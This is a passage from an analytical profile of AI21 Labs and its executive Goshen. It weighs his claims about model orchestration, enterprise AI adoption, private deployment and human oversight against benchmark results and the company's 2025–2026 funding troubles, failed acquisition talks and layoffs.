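In June 2026 AI21 published results from SWE-rebench, a set of programming tasks. Its agent used its first attempts at a problem to decide what further code to look at. Plushcap (2026), which summarises company blog posts, reports that this made it more accurate than a basic agent without raising costs. However, the benchmark comes from Nebius, as the company explains in *Behind SWE-rebench*. Nebius is a Maestro customer and had recently been in talks to buy AI21, so the test is less independent than it may look,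 though that doesn't make the result wrong. No outside test of Maestro itself seems to exist.

### Orchestration or better models

Goshen made his most ambitious case for orchestration in May 2026 on the technology podcast This Week in Startups. The notes for the episode, *Cerebras's IPO goes vertical, and the death of OpenClaw?* (2026), summarise it as "why model orchestration, not bigger LLMs, will decide who wins enterprise AI". The wording is the show's rather than his, but it fits AI21's business. The notes also describe Maestro as proprietary, unlike Jamba, and list token costs among the topics.

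The fairest way to test the claim is to run the same model with and without an orchestrator. Joongwon Kim, Wannan Yang and Kelvin Niu did this with Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. Their system runs the model several times on each problem and summarises what each attempt tried and where it failed. It then compares the attempts and uses them to produce a better one. According to Builder Daily's *Scaling Test-Time Compute for Agentic Coding* (2026), this raised the score from 70.9% to 77.6%, eliminating nearly a quarter of the failures.

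Orchestration can also make a cheap model competitive. In *Weak-Model Critic-Comparator*, the small GPT-5.4 nano wrote eight possible fixes for each problem, and the system ran them to help select one. The system scored 76.4%, level with Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 working without orchestration. The eight attempts often included a correct fix, so the system's ability to pick it out limited the score. This strongly supports Goshen's view that checking matters, at least where a computer can test an answer by running it.

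But newer models soon made both gains look small. By September 2026, Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) listed Claude Opus 5 at 97.0%, DeepSeek V4 Pro at 96.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 96.2%. All three used mini-SWE-agent, the same simple agent program that Kim, Yang and Niu started from. Orchestration had cut Opus 4.5's failure rate from about 29% to 22%, while switching to Opus 5 cut it to 3%. A company that spent months building a system around the older model would have done better to wait for the new one.

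Goshen could reply that models are unusually easy to improve at programming, because developers can train them on tasks that a computer marks automatically. Contract work offers far fewer such tasks. But this reply also weakens his own case, because an orchestrator also needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, and that will be hardest to find in the work where models most need checking.

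The distinction between model and orchestrator is also becoming less clear. The leading labs now train models to plan and to check their work before they answer, and they sell agents that run tests, use tools and divide jobs among several copies of a model. These products support Goshen's argument that one call to one model isn't enough, but a customer may now get much of the remedy from the company that supplies the model.

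AI21 can still offer a choice among competing suppliers, since a lab has little reason to send work to a rival's cheaper model. But Microsoft, a much larger competitor, also offers models from several labs through its Foundry platform, which it promotes in *The Economics of Agent Optimization*, a series of posts about lowering the cost of agents.

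## Using AI in companies: his claims and AI21's own record

Goshen set out his views on deployment mainly in the 2024 Calcalist talk and in the February 2025 column he wrote after Davos. He put unreliability first both times, but he also named obstacles that would slow a company down even if its model never made a mistake.

### What holds companies back

In the talk he grouped the obstacles under errors, opacity, efficiency and data security. Errors and opacity matter most when somebody has to answer for the result, for example when a bank must justify refusing a loan. On efficiency, he complained that the Transformer had hardly changed in seven years. On security, Calcalist quotes him saying that organisations don't want to upload trade secrets and legal contracts to cloud services. In his December 2024 column he added another obstacle, a shortage of people who can build systems out of several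 models and tools.

The remedy for one of these problems can make another worse. Suppose a model call costs 5 cents, and a system that drafts, checks, revises and checks again needs four calls instead of one. For 10,000 supply contracts a year, the bill rises from $500 to $2,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of one wrongly cancelled contract. For 10 million customer-service messages, it rises from $500,000 to $2 million, though most mistakes in those messages are cheap to fix. A company that runs its own model to protect its data also needs more of the engineers who are already hard to find.

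### The 6% figure

Goshen's only evidence that few companies had overcome these obstacles was a figure of 6%. At the conference he cited "a report published by Amazon" and said that only 6% of organisations had adopted generative AI in production, meaning in everyday use rather than in trials. Five months later he wrote in his column, as a lesson from Davos, that 6% of companies had "fully integrated AI into their operations", and gave no source.

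These are very different claims. An insurer with one chatbot answering customers has generative AI in production but is far from fully integrating it. A bank that has used machine learning to detect fraud for twenty years may have integrated AI thoroughly without using any generative AI. If only 6% of organisations had a generative system in production in September 2024, the share that had fully integrated the technology must have been smaller. Goshen probably reused the Amazon figure and described it loosely, though the share could have grown to exactly 6% by February.

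He also never said when Amazon collected the data, how many organisations it asked or what kind they were. AI adoption has changed so quickly that an undated percentage is of little use, so neither version is a reliable measure of adoption today.

Even if the 6% figure is accurate, it doesn't establish Goshen's claim at the conference that unreliability was the main reason for slow adoption. Companies may also hold back because of price, legal worries or a lack of staff, and Goshen blamed a shortage of chips for the slow spread of private AI. A survey of why companies gave up generative AI after trying it would be better evidence. Adoption could also rise a lot without any gain in reliability, because companies can start with work where mistakes do little harm.

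### Private deployment

Private deployment means running a model on a company's own servers or private cloud so that the company keeps control of its data. If a purchasing manager enters a supply contract into an ordinary online AI service, the text goes to the AI provider's computers. With private deployment, the model runs where the company already keeps the contract.

In the Davos column, Goshen wrote that demand was surging, especially in telecoms, infrastructure, transport and energy, where regulation and security concerns limit the use of the cloud. He conceded that adoption had been slower than expected, and said this was because many companies that ordered GPUs (the chips that run AI models) in early 2024 were only just receiving them. He wrote that a "massive surge" in adoption was already under way as the shortage eased, and he expected the surge to intensify. He gave no figures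 for orders, deliveries or installations.

The security argument is sound but limited. A contract that stays on the company's own systems can't leak from a supplier's servers. Information can still leak inside the company, for example if an assistant has access to every file and an employee asks it about a colleague's salary. Private deployment also doesn't improve accuracy, because a model can describe a cancellation right that isn't in the contract wherever it runs.

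The cost depends heavily on how much the company uses the model. Suppose a private server and the staff to run it cost $200,000 a year, and an outside service charges 10 cents per contract. The server is cheaper only if the company processes more than 2 million contracts a year. Below that, the company is paying extra for secrecy and control, which may well be worth the money for an electricity grid operator but probably not for a furniture shop. It is also limited to models it can run itself, which rules out most of the strongest ones because their developers keep them on their own or their cloud partners' machines.

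AI21 offered a compromise in December 2025, when it made Maestro available inside Amazon VPC, a closed-off section of Amazon's cloud that a single customer controls. In the announcement, AI21 quoted Goshen calling this "a huge leap for enterprise AI". The arrangement adds little exposure for a company that already stores its contracts on Amazon's cloud, but it doesn't help one that objects to putting its data on anyone else's machines.

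At the 2024 conference he promised those customers "private models for organizations and their server farms". AI21 stopped selling models on their own in May 2026. Companies can still run the versions of Jamba that AI21 released for download, but any that followed Goshen's advice and want to buy another private model will need a different supplier.

### Human oversight

Goshen's other condition for using AI in important work is that people monitor the system and adjust it as it runs. He didn't say who should do the monitoring or how much of the output they should look at, though whether oversight is affordable depends largely on those details.

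Suppose a legal department produces 1,000 contract summaries a month, 20 of them contain a serious error, and a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes about 167 hours. If the system picks out the 100 most doubtful summaries, and those include 16 of the 20 bad ones, checking only those takes about 17 hours and lets four bad summaries through. Whether that's acceptable depends on how much harm those four would do. The example assumes that the lawyer notices every error, which is optimistic, because people who check hundreds of correct documents in a row tend to become less attentive.

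So human oversight works best when the system is good at identifying its own doubtful answers. A reviewer gets little help from a model whose false statements sound as confident as its true ones, which means a company can't simply add oversight to an unreliable system as a separate safeguard.

### Agents, regulation and geopolitics

Goshen was sceptical about the word "agent" before Shoham made his better-known complaint about it. In the Davos column he noted that the term had been central to AI since Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook. He thought that marketing now shaped its meaning more than technical progress did, and that many products sold as agents were improved automation tools that could handle several steps but weren't fully autonomous. Even the people at Davos couldn't agree on what counted as an agent.

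He nevertheless expected a later generation of agents to replace existing ways of working rather than add to them. He could consistently think that the label was inflated and the technology important. But his forecast is hard to check because he didn't say when the change would happen or how to recognise it. AI21 also adopted the fashionable vocabulary, and Goshen called Maestro "our Agentic AI Platform" in the December 2025 announcement.

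His views on policy are much more general. He wrote that the West emphasises regulation, transparency and ethics, while the East puts technological dominance and state control first. He expected "market-shaping regulations" in 2025 and growing international tension by 2026. He wanted responsible governance that wouldn't stifle innovation, and he wanted Israel to work closely with policymakers abroad. He named no law that he supported or opposed and proposed no rules of his own, so few people would disagree with any of this.

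Goshen's geopolitical claims are also careless. He took the absence of representatives from China and Russia at Davos as a sign of division, but China's vice-premier, Ding Xuexiang, gave a speech there. And a simple contrast between East and West leaves no obvious place for Japan, South Korea or India.

Goshen doesn't appear to have spoken publicly about the risk that AI could escape human control or kill very large numbers of people. The worries he passed on from Davos were about economic inequality and privacy. Shoham called doomsday predictions dubious in his Globes interview, and the headline of an April 2026 CTech interview, *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*, sums up his position. Goshen may not agree. His own argument about costly errors could support more concern, since an unreliable system can do a lot of damage if it controls something important.

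### What happened to AI21

AI21 struggled to grow while Goshen was telling other companies what they needed. It has never published its revenue, but CTech's *AI21 never closed its reported $300 million round* put it at roughly $50 million a year at the start of 2026, about the same as in 2023. The workforce had shrunk from 260 to about 200, and a plan to hire another 100 people in 2024 had failed.

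The retreat began in April 2025, when AI21 stopped developing Wordtune. The product stayed available, and Contrary Research still listed it with 10 million users worldwide that August. Reports of a $300 million investment in AI21 led by Google and Nvidia followed in May. Many people treated the deal as done for the rest of the year, but it never closed. AI21 later explained that the investment talks had turned into talks about a sale.

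On 30 December CTech's *Nvidia in advanced talks to acquire AI21 in $2-3 billion deal* reported that Nvidia mainly wanted the staff, at an implied price of $10 million to $15 million per employee. The total price would have been 40 to 60 times AI21's estimated annual revenue. According to Globes' *After raising $700m, AI21 Labs looks for exit*, Goshen wrote to employees that both companies had denied the report, but he confirmed that AI21 was in talks with "a number of potential entities, including Nvidia".

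Shashua then told Bloomberg much the same thing, and a few days later AI21 denied ever discussing an acquisition with Nvidia. Globes' *AI21 Labs denies Nvidia acquisition talks* pointed out that this did not rule out talks about another kind of deal. Large technology companies had begun to hire a start-up's employees and license its product instead of buying the company.

After the Nvidia deal fell through, AI21 was negotiating a sale by April 2026 to Nebius, a Dutch company that rents out computing power for AI. CTech's *Nebius in talks to acquire AI21 after Nvidia deal falls through* describes the match as logical, because Nebius had just bought another Israeli start-up, Tavily, for up to $400 million and was building a platform for agents.

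Those talks failed too. On 18 May AI21 told employees that it would cut its staff from about 180 to 70 and stop selling models as standalone products, because the models didn't bring in enough money. It kept Maestro. Nebius signed a commercial agreement with AI21 instead of buying it, and Wix, an Israeli website-building company, agreed to base some of its activities on Maestro, as Calcalist reported.

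AI21 didn't break down the tens of millions of dollars in Maestro contracts by customer or say how many years they covered. Nebius had just tried to buy AI21, so its contract is weaker evidence of ordinary demand for Maestro than a contract with a bank or an insurer would be.

Shashua's decision in July to leave AI21 probably had little effect on its daily work. Globes' *Amnon Shashua doubles down on doubleAI* cites industry sources who said he had never managed the company's operations, and some who said people there barely felt his presence. He was putting most of his time into doubleAI, a start-up he co-founded in late 2023. Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence* (2026) still described him in December as gradually reducing his role at AI21, so the break may have been slower than the July reports implied.

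### Where the accounts conflict

Press reports disagree about how much money AI21 raised. Globes reported almost $700 million. Later, in *אחרי פיטורים של יותר מ-60% מהעובדים* on the Israeli news site Ynet, Orbach (2026) gave a total of about $636 million, but Orbach's English report for CTech on the same day gave $336 million. Orbach's two figures differ by exactly the $300 million round that never closed, which the Ynet article counts as AI21's last significant fundraising. The $336 million figure matches AI21's own total from November 2023 and is almost certainly right.

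It is less clear what will happen to Jamba. CTech reported that AI21 would stop developing the Jamba models. But Globes reported in *Shashua’s AI21 Labs laying off 60% of employees* that the remaining staff would keep improving the algorithms of the company's language models. AI21 itself announced only an end to sales and called the models "a major infrastructure" for its expertise. These accounts are compatible if AI21 has stopped making new Jamba models for customers but still adapts its existing technology for Maestro. That would be sensible, but AI21 hasn't confirmed it.

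The most important disagreement is about Nebius. CTech's sources said that Nebius was paying tens of millions of dollars for AI21's engineering team, which would move into Nebius's Tel Aviv offices. AI21 denied that anyone had bought the company and described a partnership in which Nebius would build Maestro into its cloud services. AI Engineer, a conference organiser, says in a company profile that Nebius also denied the reports and that the agreement is a technology licence.

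Six days before the layoffs, Nebius made a deal of the kind CTech described. SiliconANGLE's *Nebius snaps up Clarifai’s compute orchestration tech and talent* (2026) reports that Nebius recruited the core engineers of Clarifai, an American AI company, bought its patents and licensed its technology. This makes CTech's account plausible. But Nebius announced the Clarifai deal, so it is harder to see why it would hide a similar one with AI21. AI21 was still publishing research under its own name in June, and Goshen and Shoham were still speaking for it in November, so it clearly survived as a company, though some of its engineers may have moved to Nebius.

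### Why AI21 fell behind

Critics told CTech that AI21 had tried to educate the market instead of adapting to it, a habit they associated with Shashua and also saw at Mobileye. This criticism is the most relevant to Goshen's argument, because from 2023 on AI21 told businesses that they needed reliable, specialised AI more than the widely discussed general-purpose models. Its estimated revenue hardly grew over the next two years.

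That suggests that being right about the reliability problem gave AI21 little advantage in selling a solution. It doesn't show that the message was false, since customers may have agreed that reliability mattered but bought a solution from someone else, or found a newer general-purpose model reliable enough for their purposes.

CTech also blamed a lack of focus. AI21 sold a writing assistant, Wordtune, to consumers while it developed models for businesses and then an agent system, all with at most about 260 people. Each product needed its own engineers and type of marketing. Senior researchers and executives began leaving for new start-ups at about the time AI21 gave up on Wordtune.

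AI21 had also raised far less money than OpenAI and Anthropic. By Globes' count at the end of 2025, OpenAI had raised $63 billion and Anthropic $46 billion. OpenAI's total was almost 190 times AI21's $336 million. AI companies were by then competing over chips, data centres and access to customers, and AI21 mostly rented its computing power from the large cloud companies. AI21 attributed some of its difficulty in raising money to the war in Israel.

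A lack of capital can't be the whole explanation, because it was partly a result of AI21's slow growth. The Canadian company Cohere also focused on businesses and had far less money than OpenAI. CTech reported that Cohere had raised more than $2 billion and that its annual revenue was running at about $200 million, four times AI21's estimated total. Investors were therefore willing to fund a smaller company selling business AI. They probably gave Cohere more money than AI21 because it was selling more, and the money then helped it increase its sales further.

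People close to AI21 gave CTech a kinder explanation. They said the company had understood two years earlier that language models had limits and that the future lay in agents. Because the infrastructure for agents was still being developed, they said, AI21 was returning to pure technology development and needed less marketing and sales. This fits what Goshen was saying in 2024, but it doesn't explain why the company benefited so little from a change it had expected.

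Moving to Maestro hasn't taken AI21 away from large competitors either. In June 2026, about two weeks after the layoffs, Microsoft (2026) opened a private preview of an "agent optimizer". It runs a customer's agent on a set of tasks with pass-or-fail criteria and scores the result from 0 to 1. It then uses the failures to generate better configurations by rewriting the agent's instructions, adding reusable procedures or choosing a different model, and it ranks these configurations. This is very close to what AI21 now sells, and Microsoft has vastly more money and customers.

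Goshen and Shoham gave their own account to Globes in November 2026. The headline, in translation, quotes them as saying they went through "five stages of grief in an hour". In his introduction, Gilad says the interview covers mistakes along the way, a "healthy" parting from Shashua and a new product that has won an "embrace" from Nvidia. He doesn't name the product there or say what the embrace is. It could be an investment, a technical partnership or just public praise. AI21's last widely reported deal with Nvidia was the $300 million round that never closed.
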